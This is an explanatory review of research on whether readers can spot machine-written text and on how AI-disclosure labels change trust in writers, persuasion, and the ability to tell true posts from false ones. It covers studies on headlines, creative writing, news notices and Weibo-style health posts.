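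Loth and colleagues also sorted participants by their average ratings. One group, the "Skeptics", gave everything low trust ratings whether a person or a machine had written it, while the "Believers" trusted most of what they saw. The sorting method produces two groups whether or not people come in two types, so these may only be the two ends of a range. After rating about 30 fragments, participants became less accurate and increasingly called fragments fake. This looks more like fatigue than growing discernment, though few people rated that many.

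### Readers who know the machines

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first gave five freelancers 60 non-fiction articles. Half came from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and GPT-4o wrote the other half to match their titles. Four of the freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing. They identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mistook about 52% of the human-written ones for machine-written, so they did little better than chance, although they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. The fifth, who edited machine-written text every day, classified nearly all the articles correctly.

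Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience. In the first test, these experts identified 93% of the machine-written articles on average and mistook about 4% of the human ones for machine-written. Over five tests, their majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The tests included paraphrased articles, articles by the more advanced OpenAI model o1-pro, and o1-pro articles disguised to sound more human.

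Individual experts were less reliable than the majority vote of all five, which matters because most people read alone. One expert, who put too much weight on informal language, caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones. Another, who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Anthropic's model Claude, missed a fifth of Claude's articles and mistook 30% of the human-written ones in that test for AI.

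The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", formulaic structure, and vaguely optimistic conclusions. The inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word or neutral tone, so they mistook many human-written texts for AI-written ones.

A larger collection of texts gave similar results. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), 19 annotators working with 16 datasets in nine languages correctly distinguished human from machine text 87.6% of the time on average. Explaining the differences between the two in the models' prompts partly closed the gap in over half the cases, which fits Boucher's warning that tips for spotting AI soon go out of date. Because both studies tested only a few capable people, we can't tell from them how common such people are.

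These results seem to clash with Zhu and Molnar's finding that heavy users of AI trusted Alex as much as anyone else did. The simplest explanation is that people who can spot machine text don't necessarily look for it. Russell and colleagues paid their freelancers two dollars per article to look for it, and asked them to explain each decision in a paragraph. The two groups of users also differed, since someone who edits machine prose every day probably knows it better than someone who asks a chatbot for help every other day.

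The experts had also learned from text that was in effect labelled, because they knew which of it was machine-written from having asked for it or worked on it themselves. A reader who suspects that an unlabelled newspaper column is machine-written usually never finds out whether the suspicion was right. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), a Czech experiment on immediate feedback, likewise suggests that people can learn to spot such text when someone tells them the answer.

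### What people take for machine writing

Some readers wonder whether a machine wrote a text even when no researcher has asked them to. Editors of the English Wikipedia can put a banner on a page they believe contains machine-written text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026. They also surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont about what makes writing seem AI-generated.

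Students associated AI with neutral, unemotional writing, whereas Wikipedia editors associated it with an enthusiastic, promotional tone. Morgenstern and colleagues argue that people are often reacting to writing that doesn't suit its setting. A gushing encyclopedia entry seems wrong, as does a personal message that reads like an encyclopedia entry, but human writers make these mistakes too.

Wikipedia is also unusual in having rules about sources and tone, volunteers who enforce them and a published guide to the signs of AI writing. Even there, three editors placed about 70% of the tags. The reasons editors gave became shorter over time, and a growing share cited only a community noticeboard and named no feature of the text. The researchers did not check whether the tags were correct, so the rise in suspicion isn't evidence that editors got better at recognising AI text.

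Accusing someone of using AI can also be an insult. The survey included a short conversation in which one person says "this feels very chatgpt". Some students took this as a criticism of what the other person had said or done, rather than a guess about who wrote it. Some Amazon reviewers who accuse books of being machine-written may likewise just mean that the books are bad.

### What suspicion does to trust

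In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues asked people how trustworthy Airbnb hosts seemed from their profiles, all of which humans had written. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* recounts that suspicion of AI lowered trust when participants believed the profiles were a mixture of human and machine writing, but not when the researchers said that AI had written all of them. This pattern is known as the replicant effect. A mixture probably matters because it gives readers a reason to wonder who wrote each profile.

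Much of the internet now mixes human and machine writing, but Zhu and Molnar's participants took that into account only after a reminder. They rated Alex lower after hearing that either a person or a machine could have written the email, which may be a mild version of the same effect. In the Airbnb experiment, only human writers lost trust, because none of the profiles were machine-written.

Suspecting that someone used AI can even have the opposite effect from their actually using it. *Study uncovers a surprising discrepancy* (Dolan, 2023) describes experiments with smart replies, which are short, ready-made answers that a messaging app suggests and the user can send with a tap. People who chatted with the help of AI smart replies used more positive language and saw each other more positively, but they thought worse of a partner they suspected of using them. If participants formed these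 suspicions themselves, some of the dislike may have come first, because a cold or evasive partner is easier to suspect.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (November 2026) tested text that AI had actually reworked, without mentioning AI to participants. The researchers took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models rework each one using four prompts. Each of 214 participants then rated one original post and three reworked ones. Reworking raised trust by 0.016 points on a five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data make a change of more than about an eighth of a point unlikely. Three of the four prompts asked only for changes to a post's form, so there was little reason to expect trust to change unless readers noticed the AI.

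Most participants didn't notice that AI had reworked some of the posts. When they reread the posts and judged whether each was entirely human-written, they were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided the rest of the time. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the reworked ones, largely because they tended to assume a human author. Asking a model not to sound like AI didn't help to hide its involvement. Participants identified 45% of those posts as AI-altered, compared with 39% of posts from a plain request to refine the text.

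Afterwards, 64% of participants said they had judged the posts partly by whether they sounded like AI. Those who said this rated the reworked posts lower than the originals, while those who denied it rated the reworked posts slightly higher. The correlation with trust was −0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation between people. The correlation doesn't show that suspicion caused the lower ratings, because the researchers did not manipulate suspicion. Participants also answered the question after the authorship task, which could have changed how they remembered making their earlier ratings.

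If the pattern is real, it mildly supports the idea that suspicion can be selective, since these readers rated the reworked posts in particular lower. But most of the reworked posts made the same claims as the originals, so a reader who spotted one would have learned very little about whether to believe it.

### What unsuspecting readers infer about the writer

Readers who don't suspect AI can still be misled about the person whose name is on the text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their views on political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote a second paragraph from the participant's rating of the proposal, bullet points or full draft. Participants could edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed only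 23% of these paragraphs. They preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases.

Another 10,017 people, who were told nothing about AI, rated the writers' own paragraphs and the AI versions. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI versions 23.4 points more informative and judged the same writers to be 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. The AI versions also made the odds of a writer seeming better educated about five times as high, and the odds of seeming to be a native English speaker about four times as high.

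Some of these ratings could be fair, because a paragraph written with AI may contain more information. But a person's education doesn't change between drafts, so if readers rated it differently, at least one rating was wrong. AI also made writers harder to tell apart. People whose own writing sounded unconfident gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, compared with fewer than 3 for people who already sounded confident.

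Readers also acted on these impressions when money was involved. In a follow-up experiment, 802 people each had 20p and could pass some of it to a paragraph's writer. The writer would receive three times the amount and could send some back, so passing on more money showed more trust. Readers passed on 1.56p more when the writer had used AI. The difference was 2.49p for paragraphs in which AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and 0.58p for those in which it had changed this only slightly.

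Röttger and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured persuasion in 7,996 other readers. AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did, and 2.87 points further when AI had greatly changed the impression of the writer. The researchers did not randomly assign how much the AI changed this impression, so something else may have persuaded people, such as better arguments in the paragraphs that changed it most. Still, in both experiments unlabelled AI writing made readers more trusting on average, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument for exposure were right.

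Over time, people may learn that they can infer less about an author from polished prose than they used to. Molnar reports in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written* that employers have already begun to discount cover letters and to rely more on recommendations and personal contacts. This wariness comes from knowing that many applicants use AI, and it doesn't require employers to spot which letters a machine wrote. The shift also disadvantages applicants without the right contacts, however well they write.

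## Experiments on how a label changes trust in the text and its writer

In Zhu and Molnar's experiment, people who learned that a chatbot had written Alex's email thought far less of Alex than people who were told nothing about its source. This fall in ratings of a text or its writer is the disclosure penalty. Other experiments have found much smaller penalties, and some have found none.

### The standard experiment

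Researchers usually measure the penalty by randomly assigning participants to see the same text with an AI label, a label naming a human author, or no label. Because the text is identical and the assignment is random, a clear difference in average ratings must come from the label.

How much an AI label lowers trust depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with no label shows how much trust a publisher could lose by disclosing. Comparing it with a human label also includes any extra trust that people give to work they believe a person wrote. Seeing both kinds of label may increase the difference further. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) cites experiments by Longoni and colleagues in which an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines by 1.9 percentage points when each participant saw only one kind of label, and by 3.6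 points when each saw both.

Because the text never changes, these experiments can't show whether readers are right to rate it lower when it is labelled as AI-written. Manav Raj, who has studied labels on creative writing, says in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* that his results can't be used to judge how good AI writing is. Outside the laboratory, labelled articles might be less reliable on average than unlabelled ones, and trusting them less would then be a sensible guess, even though the same guess always looks like prejudice in an experiment with identical texts.

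*Man vs. machine* (2026) varied the real author as well as the label. People on the mailing lists of IFPRI, a food policy research institute, read a blog post by either a researcher or GPT-4 and were then told, truthfully or not, that a human or an AI had written it. Comparing the four combinations can separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

### Headlines and stories

Altay and Gilardi ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, in 2023, nearly 2,000 Americans saw 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Eight of the stories were true and eight were false, and ChatGPT had written four of the headlines in each set. One group of participants saw no labels. Three other groups saw AI labels on all of ChatGPT's headlines, on only half of them, or on half of ChatGPT's and half of the human-written ones. A fifth group saw false headlines labelled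 as false. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were on a six-point scale, and the rest rated how likely they would be to share them.

Labelling all of ChatGPT's headlines lowered their ratings by 0.17 points. Human headlines with a mistaken AI label lost between 0.12 and 0.20 points, depending on the comparison. The "false" label lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.56 points, about three times as much as the AI label did, so people did not take "AI-generated" to mean "false". Consistent with the lower ratings, 62% of people said that an AI label would make a headline seem less accurate to them.

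These effects are small. The AI label lowered accuracy ratings by 0.21 points, while participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones. Without labels, participants also rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions, so the label roughly cancelled out this advantage. The label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so it did not help readers tell them apart.

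Seeing AI labels had no detectable effect on people's trust in the news or in journalists, or on their ratings of unlabelled headlines. The result for unlabelled headlines counts against an implied truth effect, but the second experiment, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, was a weak test of that effect. Altay and Gilardi had told everyone, including the group that saw no labels, that any AI headline would be labelled, so both groups had the same reason to assume that a human wrote an unlabelled headline. The first experiment, in which they did not tell participants this, also found no significant effect and is somewhat more informative.

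The largest set of experiments is on creative writing. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments in which 27,491 people read poems or stories and rated qualities such as creativity, enjoyment or appeal. Ratings fell by 6.2% on average when people believed AI was involved, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a summary from Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg teaches.

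Raj and colleagues tried many ways to shrink the penalty, but none worked reliably. They changed the narrator and the characters, asked people to judge objective quality instead of artistry, and had them first read about AI's impressive abilities. In one experiment, giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture made the penalty larger, but two attempts to repeat this result failed. The final experiment used five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Readers still liked them less when they believed AI had written them, so poor AI writing can't explain the penalty.

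Authenticity may be a better explanation. Whenever Raj and colleagues measured it, people who believed that AI had written a piece found it less authentic, and this difference statistically accounted for their lower ratings. However, the researchers did not vary authenticity on its own, and someone who has come to dislike a story may be more likely to call it inauthentic.

The penalty is small enough that a single experiment can miss it. An earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported that disclosure made no meaningful difference to short stories. Several of the later experiments also found a penalty on one measure but not on another. In the only one that offered a choice with a small cost, 864 people could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece. Believing that the first piece was by AI did not significantly change how many did so. This is thin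 evidence that people who like a story slightly less will still read another, because the plain AI label had no significant effect on appeal in that experiment either.

### The writer's reputation

Trust in a person seems to fall further. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Trust fell in all of them. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. These percentages are not strictly comparable with the 6.2% for creative writing, because the scales differ and several of the tasks had little to do with writing.

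Schilke and Reimann attribute the penalty to a loss of legitimacy, the sense that someone's behaviour is proper for the setting. They suggest in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) that people still expect human effort in writing and thinking, so work seems less legitimate when its author says that AI did part of it. Evaluators who knew a lot about technology reacted the same way, and a positive view of technology made the penalty only slightly smaller.

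A later paper by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), breaks legitimacy into parts. In its main experiment, 94 people imagined working in a warehouse and read a letter in which the managing director dismissed one of their colleagues. Some saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Those who knew about ChatGPT trusted the director about 15% less, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. They also thought the director was less authentic, was less committed to the job and worked in a less typical way.

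Schilke and Reimann propose that unusual behaviour quickly alarms people, who then ask whether the person cares about the work and means what they say. The experiment can't confirm this order, because the researchers measured all three perceptions without varying any of them separately. The estimated effect could also easily be too high, because with so few participants, anything smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations would not have reached statistical significance, although a second experiment found the same pattern. Saving effort also looks especially bad in a dismissal letter.

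If typicality does matter this much, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Many people may already accept AI use. When Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people about an acquaintance who had begun using ChatGPT to screen job applicants, 54 had no concerns about whether this was socially appropriate. But Raj and colleagues saw no sign that the penalty they measured faded between March 2023 and June 2024, though that was a short period and people have had much more practice with AI since.

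Readers judge AI use most harshly in personal writing. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), 261 people in Japan read texts such as a news report, a passage from a novel, a thank-you letter and a letter to a friend in hospital. They rated the supposed author, then were told that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, with those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had actually written all the texts, and the researchers picked the highlighted sentences at random.

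Across 990 pairs of ratings, readers generally rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after the disclosure. Ratings fell further as the disclosed percentage rose. Trust, caring and likeability fell most for letters and emails to other people. But competence fell less for these messages than for factual descriptions, perhaps because writing to a friend doesn't require expertise. People who rated their own knowledge of AI highly were more forgiving.

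Participants' explanations suggest that the disclosure changed how they saw the writing itself. In 132 of 929 comments, they complained of awkward or mechanical style, although the text had not changed since they first rated it. Another 58 comments came from people who were told that AI had contributed 0% of the text, many of whom thought better of the author as a result. One praised the author's intelligence and sincerity. A false claim of human authorship can evidently improve readers' opinion of a writer. However, Nakano and colleagues may have measured a larger shift than readers would show on their own, because asking the same questions before and after the disclosure hints at the answer the researchers expect.

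Writers have a reason to stay silent about using AI, because disclosing it lowers readers' trust. But silence is risky, since Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use. Suppose that disclosure lowers trust by 16% and exposure lowers it by twice as much (the second figure is invented). A writer who thinks the chance of exposure is below 50% would then expect to lose less trust by saying nothing. Most readers are poor at spotting machine-written text, so many writers would probably put the chance much lower than that.

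### When AI only helped

Many writers use AI to tidy or extend their own work, which an "AI-generated" label doesn't describe well. In their second experiment, Altay and Gilardi gave some participants a definition of the label. One group read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its clarity and style. Another read that AI had written a first draft from the journalist's sources, and a third that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

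Only the third definition led to a significant penalty, of 0.08 points. People who saw the label without a definition marked the headlines down by about the same amount, 0.10 points. When asked what "AI-generated" meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation unless told otherwise. If so, the penalty would come partly from a misunderstanding, which publishers could correct with a better label.

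Other experiments offer less hope of this.

| Experiments | What people judged | Limited role given to AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | Headlines | Polished the text or wrote a first draft | No significant penalty |
| Raj and colleagues | Short stories | Helped a human author | Same penalty as for AI alone |
| Schilke and Reimann | The person who used AI | Only proofread, or a human checked its output | Trust still fell |
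| Nakano and colleagues | The supposed author | Wrote or edited a small share | Smaller penalty than for a large share |

For the prize-winning stories, the penalty was 0.393 points when readers were told that AI was the sole author and 0.390 when they were told it had helped a person. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that people were answering different questions. Someone judging whether a headline is accurate may be satisfied if a journalist chose the topic and the sources, while someone who values a story as one person's expression may feel that even a little AI spoils it. Admitting AI use also tells readers something about the writer's effort, regardless of who checked the result. No experiment has tested this explanation by asking the same readers all three questions about one text.

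Readers don't necessarily dislike AI-assisted writing itself. *LLM or Human?* asked 69 people with expertise in machine learning to rate research abstracts. They rated abstracts edited by a model above those written by people alone, and wholly machine-written abstracts lowest. Writers may therefore find that AI editing improves their text but that disclosing it cancels the benefit.

A longer explanation can make the AI's role seem larger instead of reassuring readers. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line notices on news articles with detailed ones, which listed what AI had done, confirmed that a human editor had checked the article and gave an address for reporting errors. On a scale from 3 to 15, average trust was 10.3 with no notice, 10.4 with one line and 9.9 with the detailed notice. Trust fell for lifestyle articles with the detailed notice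 but hardly changed for political ones. Half of the participants chose to subscribe to the fictional news outlet when it published no notices, but only 28% did after detailed ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Even so, 22 of the 34 people whose answers the researchers analysed said they preferred the detailed version.

This is not enough evidence to conclude that notices should be short. The sample was tiny, and everyone read the articles without notices first. The short and detailed notices also differed in content. For lightly edited articles, the short one mentioned only "an extra layer to the editing process", whereas the long one mentioned structuring, language and suggestions for fact-checking. People may have reacted to how much AI seemed to have done.

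Prajod and colleagues also measured how often participants checked an article's source, as a sign of useful scepticism. Participants could use a token to see where a story came from, and did so for 31% of articles with no notice, 42% with a one-line notice and 46% with a detailed one. The notices may not have caused this increase, because participants believed their tokens were limited and may have saved them for the later sessions, which were the ones with notices. In interviews, they also mentioned interest in the topic more often than trust as a reason for checking.

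### Studies that find no penalty

In *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, Licenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies of AI in the news. They counted how often presenting a story as AI-written raised or lowered its credibility (how believable people found it) and how often it changed trust (people's willingness to rely on a journalist or news organisation). They found that it did not consistently lower either one.

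| Effect of AI authorship | Studies of credibility | Studies of trust |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 6 | 0 |
| None | 8 | 6 |
| Mixed or conditional | 9 | 5 |
| Lower | 5 | 4 |

Only ten of the studies dealt with disclosure itself, and only five of those gave a usable result for credibility. Two found no effect, two found mixed effects and one found a positive effect, but that one concerned help with fact-checking rather than a label on a machine-written article. Two null results came from experiments close to the standard design. In one, researchers labelled a news article at the top as written by a human or an AI, and sometimes swapped the labels. Neither version had a clear effect. In the other, people found the same GPT-written text equally credible whether the label named an AI or a human author.

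These results deserve as much weight as any positive finding of the same size, but many of the studies were too small to detect a modest penalty. The median study had about 336 participants. With two equal groups, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The label on Altay and Gilardi's headlines probably had a smaller effect. The review can't have included their experiments, because its largest study had about 2,159 participants and their second experiment had about 3,000. Licenji and Hoxha warn against reading their counts as evidence of a general "no effect".

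The kind of text explains some of the remaining disagreement. AI authorship occasionally made news more credible, mainly in routine reporting, where readers may see automation as efficient or objective. Readers also differ. Altay and Gilardi describe a Dutch experiment in which journalists gave higher ratings to articles labelled as human-written, while other readers tended to prefer those labelled as computer-written.

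Results also depend on whether researchers ask about the text or about whoever is responsible for it. In the review, AI authorship raised credibility in six studies but never raised trust. Licenji and Hoxha suggest that people judge the quality of the information separately from whether using AI is an acceptable way to produce journalism, so someone can believe an article and still object to a newspaper having a machine write it.

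Two other experiments fit this distinction. In one by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi summarise, Americans found news articles less trustworthy, but no less accurate or fair, when they were labelled as AI-written. Listing the sources the AI had used greatly reduced the loss of trust. *LLM or Human?* cites work by Rae in which an AI label did not change trust in a text's quality but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. In both experiments, the label lowered people's opinion of how the text was produced without making them doubt its content. This may be one reason why labelled messages changed people's minds almost as much as unlabelled ones in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*.

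A reader who thinks a columnist lazy for using ChatGPT may still accept every figure in the column. A study that measures only trust in the writer could therefore find a large drop in trust even if readers were no more sceptical of the claims.

### Labels that readers miss

A label can only affect people who see it, and researchers often make sure that participants do. Nakano and colleagues interrupted participants to tell them about the AI and highlighted the sentences. Prajod and colleagues put the notice at the top of each article and told participants to read it first. Even so, six of their 40 recruits said in interviews that they had not noticed or read it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six from the analysis, so the results apply only to people who read the notices. Other participants predicted that readers would skip the detailed version, much as they accept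 cookies without reading the terms.

When some readers miss a label, the average loss of trust is smaller. If a label lowers trust by 10% among readers who notice it, but only half of all readers do, average trust falls by 5%, and a small study may report no effect. A publisher could take that result as proof that disclosure is harmless, even though half the readers still don't know that AI wrote the text.

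## Experiments on whether labels change persuasion or help readers spot falsehood

Readers who notice an AI label and think less of the text may still agree with it. To find out, researchers have to measure persuasion directly, by asking people for their opinion before and after they read something. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues did this in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, published in a journal in February 2026 and based on data from July 2024.

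### Persuasion with and without a label

Gallegos and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a message of about 100 words for each of four positions: that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs makes them less safe, that colleges should pay their athletes, and that social media platforms should be liable for what users post. They corrected the factual errors by hand, then gave each of 1,601 Americans one message, which was labelled as coming from an expert AI model, labelled as coming from a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. Participants rated their support for the position from 0 to 100 before and after reading.

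| Stated source | Average rise in support | Rated accuracy | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert AI model | 9.4 | 63.5 | 43.9 |
| Human policy expert | 10.7 | 64.8 | 45.7 |
| None | 9.4 | 63.9 | 45.6 |

The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average, and none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. Disbelief in the labels can't explain the lack of significant differences, because 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. In the group without a label, 39% thought afterwards that a person had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

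Compared with no label, the AI label changed persuasion by 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −1.73 to 1.96. Unlabelled messages moved people by 9.35 points, so the label probably removed no more than about a fifth of that effect, though the result can't prove that it removed none. The short notice about chatbots' persuasive intent that Orchinik and Rand tested cut attitude change by 48%. The labelling experiment would almost certainly have detected a reduction that large.

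The upper limit may be a little higher than a fifth. Every participant read a message, so nobody knows how far opinions would have drifted without one. If some of the 9.35 points came from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, a loss of 1.73 points would be a larger share of the real persuasion.

A penalty for the AI label is harder to rule out in the comparison with the human expert. Messages with the AI label were 1.04 points less persuasive, with an interval for the difference from −2.89 to 0.80. Among people who believed the stated source, the gap was 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. This second comparison is less reliable because it excluded 57 people from the human-label group but only 29 from the AI-label group, and people who doubt a label may differ from those who don't. Older participants were an exception to the general pattern,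 and were about 3 points less persuaded by the AI than by the human expert. Gallegos and colleagues had planned their sample to detect a difference of 3 points, and they acknowledge that a smaller one could still matter in an election.

The messages may also have weakened the label's effect. Each cited outside sources and quoted a named expert, so a reader who distrusted the AI could still be persuaded by, for example, the Food and Drug Administration figure in the message about drug imports. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that labels might reduce persuasion more when messages make vivid, personal appeals. In experiments by Ji and Zhang, which *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarises, an "AI-written" label did make corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this. The label Gallegos and colleagues used may also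 have had less effect because it called the model an "expert", which a plain "AI-generated" label would not do.

More importantly, the messages were accurate by the time anyone read them. Changing your mind after reading correct information isn't a mistake, so we can't conclude from this experiment that labels fail to protect readers from falsehood. It shows only that labelling a sound argument as machine-written didn't make readers discount it.

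### Less belief, but the same opinion

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt found that a label can affect belief and opinion differently. In mid-2024 they showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Unlike most experimenters in this field, they used a random sample of the population instead of volunteers from a survey site. For half the participants, the article ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

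The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. Support for basic income was only 0.022 points lower with the label, a difference indistinguishable from zero. This is limited evidence about whether labels reduce persuasion, because the researchers measured support only once, after everyone had read an article. We therefore don't know whether the article persuaded anybody, and if it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce.

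The label lowered rated accuracy in Britain but not in the American experiment, and this difference is harder to explain. The British fall was 4% of the scale's range, which would be 4 points on the American scale, where the averages make a fall of even 3 points unlikely. The American messages cited more evidence and came from a supposed expert, and either could have reassured readers. Familiarity with AI may also matter. Half of the British participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect on rated accuracy was 0.16 points smaller among them. That implies the label lowered ratings by roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. The American volunteers probably needed no explanation, since 39% of them used a chatbot at least about once a week.

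### Labels on true and false posts

To improve discernment, a label has to lower belief in false texts more than in true ones. Experimenters usually make AI authorship unrelated to accuracy, so the label is of little direct help in spotting false texts. In the first experiment by Altay and Gilardi, for example, ChatGPT's headlines were false as often as the human ones, so a rational participant who knew this would have ignored the label. The label could have helped only by prompting people to read more carefully, and it seems not to have done so, since it had a similar effect on true and false headlines.

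In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) showed 433 people in China eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo, between March and May 2024. ChatGPT had written all eight from articles on an official site that debunks rumours. Four posts kept the articles' scientific arguments, and four presented the rumours as fact. Each post appeared at random with or without a red line at the top reading "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI". Participants knew that some of the posts were wrong, and rated each post's reliability from 1 to 5.

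The table shows average ratings relative to correct posts with a label, worked out from the coefficients of Lin and Zhang's statistical model.

| | Correct posts | False posts | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | +0.21 | −0.63 | 0.84 |
| AI label | 0 | +0.09 | −0.09 |

The label made readers rate correct posts 0.21 points less credible and false posts 0.71 points more credible. They could tell the two apart reasonably well when the posts had no label, but rated both about the same when they did.

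The label raised ratings of false posts more among readers who liked AI. It raised ratings of the false food posts by 1.42 points among readers with relatively favourable attitudes to AI (one standard deviation above the average), compared with 0.69 points among those with relatively negative attitudes. The label lowered ratings of correct posts mainly among readers with negative attitudes. Their ratings of the correct food posts fell by 0.44 points, compared with 0.19 points among readers with favourable attitudes. For correct posts about disease, ratings fell by 0.22 points among readers with negative attitudes and did not fall among those with favourable attitudes. How much readers cared about the topic made little consistent difference.

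Lin and Zhang explain the pattern with two stereotypes about machines. People think of AI as objective, so the label makes a false claim seem more factual and they accept it without much scrutiny. They also think of AI as cold and lacking human expertise, so they value its explanations less, which matters for correct posts because much of their value lies in a good explanation. Lin and Zhang add that official optimism about technology in China may strengthen the first stereotype, which would explain why Western researchers haven't found the same pattern.

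The difficulty with this account is that readers would have to apply one stereotype to false posts and the other to true ones, without knowing which was which. They might have responded to differences in style, since the prompts asked for scientific arguments in one set and pseudo-science in the other, but Lin and Zhang did not measure whether readers applied either stereotype. A simpler possibility is that people who saw the label judged the post by its source and stopped paying attention to its content. That would move the ratings of true and false posts closer together, as happened in the experiment. The word "detected" may also have suggested to some readers that the platform had inspected the post and let it stand.

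The study also used only eight posts. Among people with average attitudes, the label raised the false food posts' scores by 1.05 points. If both topics counted equally towards the overall rise of 0.71, the false disease posts' scores must have risen by only about 0.4. Each topic had just two false posts, so more than half of the most surprising effect depends on two claims about food. Lin and Zhang found no sign that differences between individual posts explained their result, but they acknowledge that having so few posts made this a weak test.

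The experiment is good evidence that a label can reduce discernment, at least for these posts and these readers, most of whom were under 40 and had degrees, but it isn't enough to expect the same elsewhere. Altay and Gilardi's label lowered belief in false headlines. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* cites 2024 work by Li and Yang, which found that an AI label had no significant effect on machine-written or human-written content. None of the three results shows that a label helps readers tell true text from false.

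### What readers infer from a missing label

The best-known evidence for the implied truth effect comes from fact-checkers' warnings. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed Americans true and false headlines in the style of Facebook posts, with warnings on some of the false ones. The two experiments had 6,739 participants, according to MIT News. The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them but made false headlines without a warning seem more accurate.

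This happens because a missing warning can mean either that nobody has checked the story or that somebody has checked it and found nothing wrong. A reader who gives any weight to the second possibility will trust the story more than if warnings didn't exist.

In the first experiment, warnings lowered belief in the headlines that carried them by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and raised belief in the others by 1.1 points, as Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, recalculate. The side effect was about a third as large as the intended one, but it applies to every false headline that the fact-checkers miss. Suppose that both effects stay the same however many warnings there are. If a share s of false headlines carries a warning, average belief in false headlines changes by

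−3.2s + 1.1(1 − s)

which is negative only if s is above about 26%. Fact-checkers who reached one false headline in ten would then slightly increase belief in falsehoods overall. In practice, readers who rarely see a warning probably infer less from its absence, so the real threshold may be lower.

The main evidence on AI labels for text is still Altay and Gilardi's finding of no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. In their second experiment, labels raised ratings of unlabelled headlines by 0.04 points on a six-point scale, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.11. This doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one Pennycook and colleagues found for warnings, which would be about 0.06 points on that scale. AI labels may have a smaller effect, however, because readers don't treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false" and so have less reason to treat the lack of a label as meaning "true".

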